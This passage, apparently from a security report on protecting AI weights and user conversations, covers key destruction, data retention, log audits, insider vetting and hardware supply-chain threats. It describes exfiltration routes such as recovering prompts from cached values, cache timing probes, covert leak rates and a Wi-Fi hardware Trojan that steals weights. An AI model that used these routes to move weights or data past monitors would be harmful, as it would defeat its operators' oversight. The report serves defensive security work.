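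A matching hash shows that the ciphertext is intact but not that anyone can still decrypt it. Operators sometimes delete data by destroying its key, and losing a key by accident has the same effect. The custodians should therefore meet every year or two, rebuild the master key inside an HSM and decrypt a test file. Manufacturers also discontinue HSMs. When this happened to ICANN's, ICANN created a new root key on another company's hardware. A new key alone isn't enough for an archive, because its old files can only be decrypted with the old one. The archive has to transfer the old key to new hardware or re-encrypt the files while the old HSMs still work.

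Nobody needs a retired model from day to day, so its master key doesn't have to exist in one piece between tests. The operator can keep only the key's shares, in separate safes, which leaves no online device for a hacker to attack. The operator should also decide in advance who will inherit or destroy the shares and tapes if the company closes, because Anthropic's commitment lasts only as long as the company, and the tapes could easily last longer.

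## Inference data from prompt to deletion

An archive has to keep old weights readable for decades, but the harder problem with conversations is usually deleting them, because a single exchange can leave copies in several places. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a diagnosis in a conversation of 2,000 tokens, or about three pages. The table shows where the text would go in a typical commercial service.

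| Step | Form | Who could read it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request on its way | Encrypted | The operator's front-end servers, or only the TEE | Under a second |
| Processing | Plain text in memory | Administrators of an ordinary server; nobody outside a TEE that holds | Seconds to minutes |
| Cached intermediate values | Numbers that someone with the model can turn back into text | Whoever can read the cache | Minutes to hours |
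| Answer and chat history | Encrypted on the way, then stored with the account | The user, anyone with the user's password, staff with access to the store | Until the user deletes it |
| Abuse-monitoring log | Encrypted on disk, usually under the operator's key | Automated scanners and approved reviewers | Often 30 days |
| Backup | Encrypted copies of the history and log | Anyone who can restore it and has the key | Weeks or months after the original is gone |
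| After deletion | Leftover ciphertext | Nobody, if every copy of the key is gone | Until someone overwrites it |

The first row depends on where decryption happens. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In one, the provider decrypts the request at its front end and passes it to the model, so the provider can read it even if the model runs in a TEE. In the other, the user's device checks the TEE's attestation and encrypts the prompt with a public key from that attestation, so only the TEE can decrypt it.

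The cached values are lists of numbers that a model stores for every token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time it adds a word. In a typical open model with 70 billion weights, they take up about 320 kilobytes per token, or 650 megabytes for the patient's conversation, whose text takes up about 8 kilobytes. Operators often move them to cheaper memory or a drive while waiting for the user's next message. Someone with the weights can probably recover the text by trying every possible next token and keeping the one that reproduces the stored numbers, so a deletion rule that covers only text would leave a recoverable copy. If customers share a cache, one customer can also test guesses about another's prompt, because the model responds faster when the beginning of a prompt is already cached.

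### Why an outbound cap does little here

A cap of 25 kilobits per second makes stealing a trillion-weight model take ten years, but the patient's three-page conversation can still be stolen in just over a second. Lowering the cap doesn't solve this, because the link has to carry every answer to its user and can therefore carry stolen conversations whenever traffic is light. Inspecting the answers for hidden data doesn't help enough either. An undetected leak of 48 bits per second would need 750 years to carry out a compressed copy of the weights, but it could carry out one such conversation every 11 minutes, or about 47,000 a year.

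One sentence with a name and a diagnosis may be enough for blackmail, whereas 1% of a model's weights is almost useless to a thief. Stored conversations also accumulate. The 20,000 users that the 25-kilobit cap can serve receive about 270 megabytes of answers daily. An intruder who gets in once would find about 8 gigabytes of answers if the operator deletes everything after 30 days, but nearly a terabyte after ten years without deletion. Deletion protects much less against an intruder who stays and copies conversations as they arrive.

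An operator can decide for itself how much risk to take with its own weights, but conversations contain other people's secrets. Some of those people never used the service, such as a patient whose doctor pasted a letter about them into the chat.

### Services that keep nothing

Apple sends requests that are too demanding for its devices to servers. *Private Cloud Compute* requires these servers to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs or for debugging. Apple's own staff must not be able to see the data during processing.

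Apple first ran Private Cloud Compute only on its own chips. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes its extension in 2026 to Google's data centers, where it runs on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors under the same rule. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, to make planted machines easier to detect. Where a corrupted component could leak user data, the attestation must trace back to at least two independent vendors, so one stolen signing key isn't enough to forge it. The software that runs the model restarts often, which limits how long an intruder can stay in it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

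A user can't see whether a remote server keeps a log. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting every party audit the source code of the program inside the TEE. Each party should then build the program and compare results, because a party that built it alone could add hidden logging. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish the software behind its confidential service so that auditors can make the same check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the audit as optional, but a customer who can't do one has to trust the model's owner.

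If such a service works as designed, a brief break-in exposes only the conversations in progress. But the operator has few records for working out whose conversations the intruder saw.

Keeping no data also prevents an assistant from remembering earlier tasks. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) introduced Google's system of that name as a private way to use Gemini models in the cloud. The system originally erased all context after each task. Google now plans to store each user's context in an encrypted database, with the keys only on the user's devices, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). A TEE will decrypt the context for each request and encrypt it again afterwards. This is a reasonable compromise, but unlike the original design, it leaves stored context that a thief could copy and keep until the encryption fails.

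### Records for abuse detection and courts

Some misuse can be detected only by looking at several requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. For this reason, Anthropic has kept business customers' prompts and answers for its most capable models since June 2026, including those of customers who previously had zero retention. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

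Several customers objected. Booz Allen barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work, and Palantir pressed for an irrevocable promise of zero retention, according to NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reported that a large US utility canceled a planned test.

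OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic announced a similar option two weeks later in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and began rolling out an early version on November 23. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic's software scans logs in the customer's cloud account and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can open the conversation.

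The table gives the terms in force in early December 2026. Those for Anthropic's models come mainly from Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

| Service | What the company keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, standard terms | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days, longer for safety investigations or legal duties |
| The same models with customer-held logs | Alerts; the customer keeps the text | The customer must keep the text for 30 days |
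| Fable for eligible businesses, temporary terms | No prompts or answers | Until customer-held logs replace these terms |
| OpenAI's API with zero retention | Only images flagged as possible child sexual abuse | As long as review and reporting require |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Nothing | Not applicable |

Consumers get different terms. In 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for consumers who don't opt out of having their chats used for training, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek news report. Even under zero retention, OpenAI and Anthropic still collect metadata from business customers, according to Tom's Hardware. One of those customers, the telecoms company C Spire, believes this metadata includes which applications connect to the model.

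When customers hold their own logs, an intruder at Anthropic no longer finds every customer's conversations in one place. But each customer has to protect its own log, and some will do it badly. A malicious customer might also try to delete or alter its log before the next scan.

Courts can override a deletion policy. In May 2025 US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers had requested the order in their copyright suit against OpenAI. It covered even chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026.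 The preservation order did not affect business customers with zero retention, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

### Checking records without disclosing them

An outside inspector may need to know what a facility's models did without reading its users' conversations. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this for international AI agreements:

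1. A simple device on the network cable computes a hash of each group of data packets and signs it.
2. The hashes go to the inspector and the operator. The operator recomputes them to make sure that the device has sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the plain text, with a list of which hashes belong to which files.
4. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator brings the matching text into a secure room inside the facility.
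5. Computers trusted by each side check the text against the hashes, rerun the model to confirm the answers and look for violations. They release only a verdict in a format agreed beforehand.

The operator can't rewrite a record afterwards, because finding a different text with the same hash is practically impossible. The inspector can't recover a long text from its hash, but could guess a short one such as "yes" and check whether the hashes match. Adding a secret random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

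If a fraction f of the records breaks the rules, n random samples include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1%, 300 samples have a 95% chance of including a bad record. If f is one in a million, the chance is 0.03%. Sampling is therefore good at detecting systematic cheating but will probably miss a single stolen or forbidden conversation.

The secure room can also leak a little information, because a computer rigged to fail checks could reveal one bit with each failure. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to agree on a limit for such faults. The proposal also conflicts with early deletion. An operator who can't produce the text for a chosen hash fails the inspection, so the inspector can only choose records the operator must still keep. Cankaya would like to recheck old records with newer software, which favors keeping them longer. For conversations, a 30-day inspection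 window seems better, even if some cheating goes undetected.

Nobody has built Cankaya's system, which is a working draft, but a small pilot tried a related kind of secure enclave. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which OpenMined, a privacy technology group, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The institute wanted to test a model without revealing its questions, and Anthropic wanted to keep the model secret. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions.

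A researcher wrote the test program using made-up versions of two organizations' material. Each organization reviewed and signed the program, then encrypted its real material and sent it to a trusted execution environment (TEE) with an Nvidia H100 GPU. The TEE ran the program, sent the results to the researcher and shut down. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call.

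That delay would matter less in an audit of logs, because both sides could approve one program and run it on thousands of samples. The pilot didn't test such an audit, and its participants were cooperating, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work between rivals. Trask and colleagues also left the model's architecture visible.

### Deletion by destroying the key

Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the drive's index, and the data stays until something overwrites it. Solid-state drives make overwriting unreliable because they write new data to different cells. An operator can avoid the problem by encrypting each day's log with a new key and destroying that key after 30 days. This makes every encrypted copy of that day's log unreadable at once, including those on backup tapes and broken drives. The operator never has more than about 30 keys, which take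 up less than a kilobyte.

If all of a day's conversations share one key, deleting that key to erase one patient's conversation early also erases everyone else's from that day. Erasing conversations individually requires a separate key for each. If the 20,000 users each have five conversations a day, 30 days of logs need three million keys. The operator would probably keep these in a database, wrapped under a master key in an HSM. Staff routinely back up databases, so copies of deleted keys could survive in the backups.

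Those backups can undo the deletion. Anyone who restores last week's copy of the database gets the deleted keys back, and the master key still unwraps them. If the operator makes daily backups and keeps each for 90 days, a conversation deleted on day 30 remains recoverable until about day 120.

A better arrangement is to wrap each day's conversation keys under a daily master key that never leaves the HSMs, and destroy that master key after 30 days. Old database backups are then useless. If the HSMs failed, the operator could lose up to a month of data, which is tolerable for logs but wouldn't be for weights. If five custodians hold shares of a master key and any three can rebuild it, at least three must destroy their shares before the key is unrecoverable.

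Destroying keys has no effect on unencrypted copies, such as a reviewer's notes, a crash report or flagged conversations that engineers use to improve the abuse detector. An HSM can sign a record that it destroyed a key, but the record doesn't prove that nobody copied the text first.

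## People with access and daily operations

The defenses described so far all depend on people with legitimate access. Custodians hold key shares, engineers approve software, reviewers open flagged conversations and technicians work in the server hall. An attacker who recruits one of them can bypass much of the protection provided by the fence, the shielding and the encryption.

### The five sensitivity levels

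Thiergart and colleagues assign every position at the company to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the weights and the systems that protect them. SenL-1 is for positions with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights.

| Level | Checks | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Confidentiality and monitoring |
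| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Form, plus interviews with the candidate and references | Also giving notice of travel, and dual authorization |
| SenL-5 | As for SenL-4 | Also special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving |

The screening form is modeled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances, but the company can check the answers only against sources open to private employers. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. It also rescreens people when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up a warning sign.

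Access tends to accumulate because people keep old permissions when they change roles, and provisional access granted during vetting can last longer than intended. Setting permissions to expire unless a manager renews them reduces the danger from forgotten access.

### Two people in the room, two signatures on a command

Only SenL-5 staff may enter a protected zone unescorted, and they must go in pairs, so a visiting engineer needs two of them as escorts. Keeping one pair on duty around the clock takes 336 staff-hours a week, or about ten people working 35 hours each. If one member of the pair is out sick when a server fails, the other will be tempted to go in alone.

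The operator can prevent anyone from entering alone by setting the entrance's interlocking doors to open only for two people who each prove their identity. But this doesn't ensure that the second person pays attention. US rules for nuclear weapons require each member of a pair to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized act. A guard who can't tell a memory module from a spying device doesn't meet that standard, and even a competent partner may stop watching after several hundred uneventful shifts.

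Dual authorization requires two people to approve any operation on the weights or their keys, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. The operator can enforce this by splitting a key between them or by using software that waits for two signatures. Keeping each signing key on a personal hardware token prevents one person from giving both approvals by typing both passwords. Because the weight enclave runs only tested and signed code, approving an operation often means approving a program. An approver with an hour for 40 requests has 90 seconds for each, which is too little time to read all but the shortest programs.

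NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Suppose an adversary has recruited two of 20 custodians. If custodians choose their own partners, the two can work together whenever they like. If a computer picks pairs at random, each draw has a 1 in 190 chance of pairing them. With one sensitive operation a day, the chance that they are paired at least once in a year is 85%. With four operations a year, the chance is 19% over ten years. Rotation therefore helps mainly when sensitive operations are rare.

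NIST also warns that waiting for a second approval can be dangerous when people must react immediately. Operators therefore tend to create emergency overrides, which an attacker can exploit by causing an emergency, for example by setting off a fire alarm. A safer rule would require two people for copying or moving the weights or restarting the system. One person could still take any action that makes the weights less accessible, such as cutting the power, although this would also let a lone saboteur shut down the site.

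### What went unnoticed at Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, shows how ordinary monitoring can fail. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had guards, cameras, restricted floors and two-factor authentication. It logged file transfers and automatically flagged employees whose badge and network login appeared in different places. Google also restricted the documents to staff who needed them, but Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued many were open to a wide range of employees and contractors.

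For nearly a year starting in May 2022, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages. The pages described the chips and software of Google's AI data centers and did not include model weights.

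Google first noticed an upload in December 2023, when Ding sent more files from China. Ding told an investigator that the files were evidence of work done at Google, and signed a statement that no copies remained. Later that month Ding downloaded the stolen files to a home computer and resigned. Around December 29, Google learned that Ding had presented a startup to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It then cut off Ding's access, searched old logs and found the earlier uploads, the first of which was 19 months old. Camera footage showed a colleague (an intern, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*) scanning Ding's badge on three days when Ding was in China.

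A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than 12 months in prison, fined $25,000, and ordered to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

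The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went unnoticed for 19 months, and a trained agent could probably do better. Google's logs contained the evidence the whole time, so recording more data would not have solved the problem.

Such evidence goes unread partly because of false alarms. If software monitors 200 people and wrongly flags 1% of their working days, it produces about 500 false alerts a year, or 5,000 in ten years. If a real spy triggers ten alerts in that time, an analyst who dismisses every alert is right 99.8% of the time. Searching a person's full history after any confirmed violation would take little effort, and in Ding's case it might have exposed the theft three weeks earlier.

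Other insiders have received longer sentences. The engineer Gong Chenguang got 46 months for stealing trade secrets about detecting nuclear missiles, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*. Gekker and colleagues describe North Koreans who used stolen identities and AI-generated photos to get remote IT jobs in the US. Requiring people to work on site, as a protected zone does, makes this kind of fraud much harder.

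### Five hundred people in ten years

Suppose 200 people have access at any one time, and 15% of them leave each year and are replaced. With 30 newcomers a year, about 500 people have access over ten years. Suppose also that an adversary recruits one person in 1,000. This rate is invented, since nobody publishes a real one. If recruitments are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, and the chance of at least two is 9%.

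| Situation | At least one recruit | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, no turnover | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 people, 15% turnover, ten years | 39% | 9% |
| 50 people, 15% turnover, ten years | 12% | 0.7% |
| 200 people, 15% turnover, recruits clustered | 9.9% | 9.6% |

Two recruits can defeat the two-person rule only if they have access at the same time, so the 9% figure somewhat overstates that risk. Cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 50 reduces the chance of two recruits by more than a factor of ten, which is probably a larger reduction than any improvement in vetting would achieve.

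The weak point is the assumption that employees are compromised independently of one another. An employee recruited by an intelligence service can tell it which colleagues are in debt or unhappy, and can recommend its next candidate for a job. US prosecutors said that Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015. One looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts and fled to Saudi Arabia. The other received a prison sentence of three and a half years.

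The last row of the table assumes a 10% chance that a capable service makes the facility a priority and recruits one person in 100, and a 90% chance that nobody recruits anyone. The average rate is still one in 1,000. A facility is now less likely to have any recruit, but if it has one, it almost certainly has another. SL5 is meant for facilities that are priority targets, so the operator should assume that two custodians may be working together and make sure that the outbound cap still holds if they are. The two-person rule protects much better against someone acting alone than against two people working together.

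### Private vetting or government clearance

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the SL5 draft's vetting requirement, offers two ways to vet staff. The government can investigate them under a formal partnership, which the task force says gives the strongest assurance. Alternatively, companies can use the five levels on their own, though the task force says they would benefit greatly from government information.

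The main argument for government vetting is that it can uncover more. Gekker and colleagues note that commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. Clearance investigations also examine finances, foreign contacts, drug use and mental health treatment, sometimes with a polygraph test, and lying can have legal consequences. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which proposes similar checks for AI models, adds that the US government vets cleared people continuously and monitors activity on its classified networks. A government may also know from its own intelligence that a candidate has met a foreign spy, which a company would struggle to discover on its own.

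Clearance checks have missed serious spies. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nearly nine years and passed two polygraph tests during that time. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate the risk. A clearance check on Ding in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the thefts and the Chinese job offer came three years later. Continuous vetting might have detected the job or the five months Ding spent in China from October 2022.

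US law limits how closely a private employer can copy government vetting. Most private employers may not use polygraph tests, and disability law restricts questions about mental health. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that AI companies may need exemptions from employment law, and cites nuclear regulation as a precedent. Private owners of US nuclear plants must carry out psychological assessments and FBI record checks before giving anyone unescorted access.

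US employers generally can't reject permanent residents for not being citizens unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. Ding was a permanent resident from 2021. Clearances normally require citizenship, and the Government of Canada (2025) has a similar rule for top-secret positions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that American leadership in AI depends partly on scientists from abroad. A citizenship rule would therefore do serious harm to a research laboratory, but it would be easier to accept at a facility that only runs finished models and mostly needs technicians and custodians.

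Vetting also creates files that would help a spy choose whom to approach. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. A company that collects similar records should delete the details once it has made its decision. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly strict rules can slow research and put off talented applicants.

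There are options between the two. Gekker and colleagues describe tailored government checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, that don't lead to a formal clearance. Under the UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021), accredited companies can sponsor their own employees for government vetting. In principle, the work need not be classified. US national security vetting already covers some positions without access to classified information, according to the *PV Basics Fact Sheet*. A tailored check for the small group of SenL-5 custodians looks like the best compromise because it supplies information that companies can't get themselves, though it is less attractive to a company that worries about its own government.

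### Threats, departures and the cost of monitoring

Someone can pass every check and then receive a threat against a relative. Dual authorization makes such threats less useful, because the victim can't release the weights alone. The victim can ask for help with a duress code, a second PIN that opens the door normally but silently alerts the guards. Nevo wants clear procedures for reporting threats to government agencies, and possibly special protection for people who could undermine security on their own. Staff will report a threat only if they expect help and don't fear losing their jobs. The UK government's *IPSA Accreditation Guide* (2021) treats welfare support as part of looking after vetted staff, along with monitoring and discipline.

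With 30 departures a year, someone leaves about every 12 days, and the operator has to cancel that person's badge, accounts, tokens and any key share. If the operator misses one of these in 1 of every 100 departures, the chance of at least one miss in ten years is 95%. Credentials that expire daily would remove most of this leftover access. Access to the weights should also end on the day someone resigns. Ding kept network access for about three days after resigning, and Google cut it off because of his startup.

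SenL-5 staff must accept restrictions after they leave, but California, where many AI companies operate, bans most non-compete agreements. Whatever contracts they sign, former staff will still remember the guards' routines and their colleagues' weaknesses, so the operator has to change those routines from time to time.

Monitoring can also discourage people from speaking up. NIST notes that personnel records are useful because conflicts at work precede some insider crimes, but that using them raises privacy concerns. If employees learn that a quarrel with a manager or a visit to a therapist counts against them, they will hide both, and the operator will lose some of its earliest warnings.

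The delays are easier to estimate. If 200 people each lose 15 minutes a day to doors, approvals and waiting for a partner, the facility loses 50 hours of work a day, about as much as six full-time employees do. A facility that only runs finished models can probably accept that. Researchers who need a second signature for every experiment would lose much more time and have more reason to get around the rule.

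## Equipment arriving, under repair and leaving

An operator can limit how many people enter the protected zone but still has to bring in thousands of machines that strangers built and transported. From manufacture to destruction, an accelerator goes through seven stages, each with its own threats.

| Stage | Threat | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Someone alters the chip or its firmware | Supplier inventory, screened developers |
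| Shipping | Theft, substitution or an added part | Verified carriers, tracked transport |
| Acceptance | An altered unit passes as genuine | Identity checks, X-rays, electrical tests |
| Installation | A technician adds a device or loads altered firmware | Two-person rule, signed firmware |
| Repair | The same, thousands of times | Inspected spares kept inside |
| Return | A part leaves with data or keys in it | Keeping failed parts |
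| Disposal | Data or keys survive in scrap | Destruction on site |

US guidance on these stages is still incomplete. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for NIST, leaves the supply chain to a companion project. Thiergart and colleagues mostly refer companies to NIST's general supply-chain guidance. They want the operator to list its suppliers by how critical they are, assess them continuously and bind the suppliers' own suppliers to the same terms.

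### Alterations at the factory

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for small wireless devices. It reads the weights from memory and hides one byte in each Wi-Fi transmission by slightly weakening some of the frequencies in the opening signal. The receiver still works normally, and someone nearby can collect the bytes. The Trojan increased the circuit's logic by about 1% and could leak the largest of four test models within two hours.

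The test board was too small to hold an accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The radio part of the attack also wouldn't work in a protected zone, where the SL5 draft bans wireless devices. Even at 1,000 transmissions per second, leaking Kimi K3's weights would take 49 years, although leaking a 256-bit key would take only 32 transmissions. The Trojan's size is more worrying, because it added only about 350 units of logic, which would be extremely hard to find in a data-center chip with many billions of transistors.

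Thiergart and colleagues want chipmakers to protect accelerators against tampering during design and manufacture, because a hidden circuit can bypass every later defense. The US government's Trusted Foundry program could supply some safer components, but private companies can use it only if they work for the government. An operator should therefore assume that some accelerators may be malicious, and rely on shielding and the outbound cap to limit what those accelerators can send out.

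### Stolen truckloads

New accelerators hold no weights, so a thief who steals a truckload gets only the hardware. Such thefts still matter for security because they show how easily someone can take control of a shipment.

Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) quotes a WIRED report by Paresh Dave and Aarian Marshall that describes two cases. In each, private guards in an unmarked car followed a truck going from Silicon Valley to Southern California. One escort stopped after another driver rear-ended it and fled. In the other case, a car knocked the escort into a spin. Both trucks drove on and disappeared.

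WIRED's main source was Gerardo Pachuca, a former Los Angeles sheriff's detective. WIRED could not independently verify the incidents, though two freight-security experts had heard about the attacks. According to TechSpot, nobody was injured, and Pachuca suspects that the truck drivers took part. Both carriers used federal registration numbers that the previous owners had recently sold, which can make a fraudulent company look established.

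An NBC News investigation described two similar thefts of loads worth about $13 million and $10 million. IBTimes UK's *Organised Thieves Steal Over $100M in AI Data Centre Equipment* gives their destinations as Georgia and Texas, so it is unclear whether they are the same cases. Off-duty police officers helped escort the first load. The second had a tracker, but someone had apparently faked its coordinates.

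Thieves can also steal cargo without a collision. In Oakland on August 29, a truck picked up six pallets of Nvidia cargo worth a reported $11.4 million and disappeared, according to L.A. Times' *$11.4 million in Nvidia cargo reportedly stolen in Oakland heist* (2026). Police received the theft report 15 days later. Fortune (2026) describes an earlier theft of more than $7 million in Nvidia chips from a California warehouse, within a day of their scheduled delivery.

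CargoNet, which tracks cargo crime, estimated losses of $304.6 million in the US and Canada in the second quarter of 2026. This was more than double the year before, although the number of thefts fell by 26%. Tom's Hardware's *Cargo thieves ram security escorts to hijack AI hardware shipments in California* links thieves' interest in AI hardware to US export controls. An Nvidia server that costs about $550,000 in the US sells for more than $1.1 million in China.

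These thieves want to resell the hardware, but a spy agency would want an altered shipment to arrive on time. A fake carrier could take the truck to a workshop overnight, add a part to a few servers and deliver the shipment in the morning. Trackers help only if someone investigates every unexplained stop, and a faked signal can hide a stop. The operator could send its own vetted staff to collect the equipment at the factory. It should also treat any hardware that is stolen and then recovered as compromised.

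Identity checks make substitution harder. The manufacturer can send a list of the chips' built-in identities by a separate route, and each accelerator can then prove on arrival that it holds the matching secret key. But a genuine chip will pass this check even if someone has added a spying device to the board around it.

### Inspecting a sample

Suppose 10 of 10,000 accelerators are altered and inspectors examine 300 at random. Each altered unit has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The inspectors therefore have a 26% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, they need to examine about 2,600.

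This assumes that an inspector recognizes every altered unit. If the chance of recognizing one is s and the inspectors examine a fraction f of the delivery, the chance of finding at least one of ten altered units is about 1 − (1 − fs)¹⁰.

| Chance of recognizing an altered unit | Chance that inspecting 300 finds one | Units to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26% | 2,600 |
| 50% | 14% | 5,200 |
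| 20% | 6% | Out of reach; inspecting all 10,000 gives 89% |

Even the lower rows are probably optimistic, because they are calculated as if each altered unit gave a separate chance of detection. If all ten altered units contain the same hidden circuit, a given method will probably detect all of them or none. If the method has a 50% chance of working, inspecting the whole delivery still gives only a 50% chance of finding anything.

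Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. An X-ray can reveal an extra chip on a circuit board if inspectors can compare it with an image of a trustworthy board, but ordinary X-rays can't reveal a few hundred changed logic gates. Inspectors would have to search for those by taking the chip apart layer by layer, which destroys it. At the 100-megawatt site, the hardware costs about $55,000 per GPU, so destroying 2,600 units would cost roughly $140 million.

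They also want companies to test whether a sample of accelerators blocks the host's access to memory, produces valid attestations and rejects unsigned firmware. These tests can expose a missing or broken protection, but they would not detect a Trojan that leaves all three protections working.

Inspecting a sample of the units in a delivery makes the most sense for detecting parts added in transit, because inspectors can recognize many such parts and the attacker can't predict which units the inspectors will choose. The rest of the delivery has to stay in quarantine until the inspection is finished. If the inspectors find one altered unit, they should check every unit in the delivery.

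### Why parts keep failing

At this scale, machines break down daily. If they didn't, an operator could avoid most of these risks by filling a hall with inspected machines and sealing it for ten years. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 2.6 million minutes, so 100,000 links would average one failure every 26 minutes.

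Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a smaller cluster of newer Blackwell GPUs. The last column applies each rate to the 100-megawatt site's 57,600 GPUs.

| Cluster | Reported rate | Per 100 GPUs a year | Per day at the 100-megawatt site |
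|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 17 | 27 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers a day | 10, at eight GPUs per server | 17 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 29 | 46 |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 22 | 35 |

The definitions differ, and the Lablup sample is small. The rates have not clearly improved since 2024, although Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster did better than its Llama 3 cluster. *SIGMA* (2025) found frequent disruptions on recently introduced accelerators, so a site that always buys the latest chips may need the most repairs just after delivery.

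Most interruptions probably don't require a new part. Salpekar and colleagues traced 78% of theirs to hardware, but that figure includes errors that clear after a restart. In the Lablup cluster, GPU error codes identified ten failures. The recommended response to each was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, all of which staff can do remotely.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM and says many failures require repair by the vendor. If these are percentages of servers, a site with 7,200 eight-GPU servers would have about 5 to 12 failures a day, or 18,000 to 44,000 in ten years. Anyone who opens a server to repair it has an opportunity to add a board like the one in the DDRop attack.

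### Four ways to deal with a broken server

Operators can leave faulty machines in place and stop using them. Lablup's operators kept 3 of 63 servers as spares and excluded faulty machines from new jobs. Just three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, so disconnecting a few bad machines can prevent many problems. This works better for inference than for training, because a broken GPU can stop an entire training run but interrupts only one of many copies of the model during inference.

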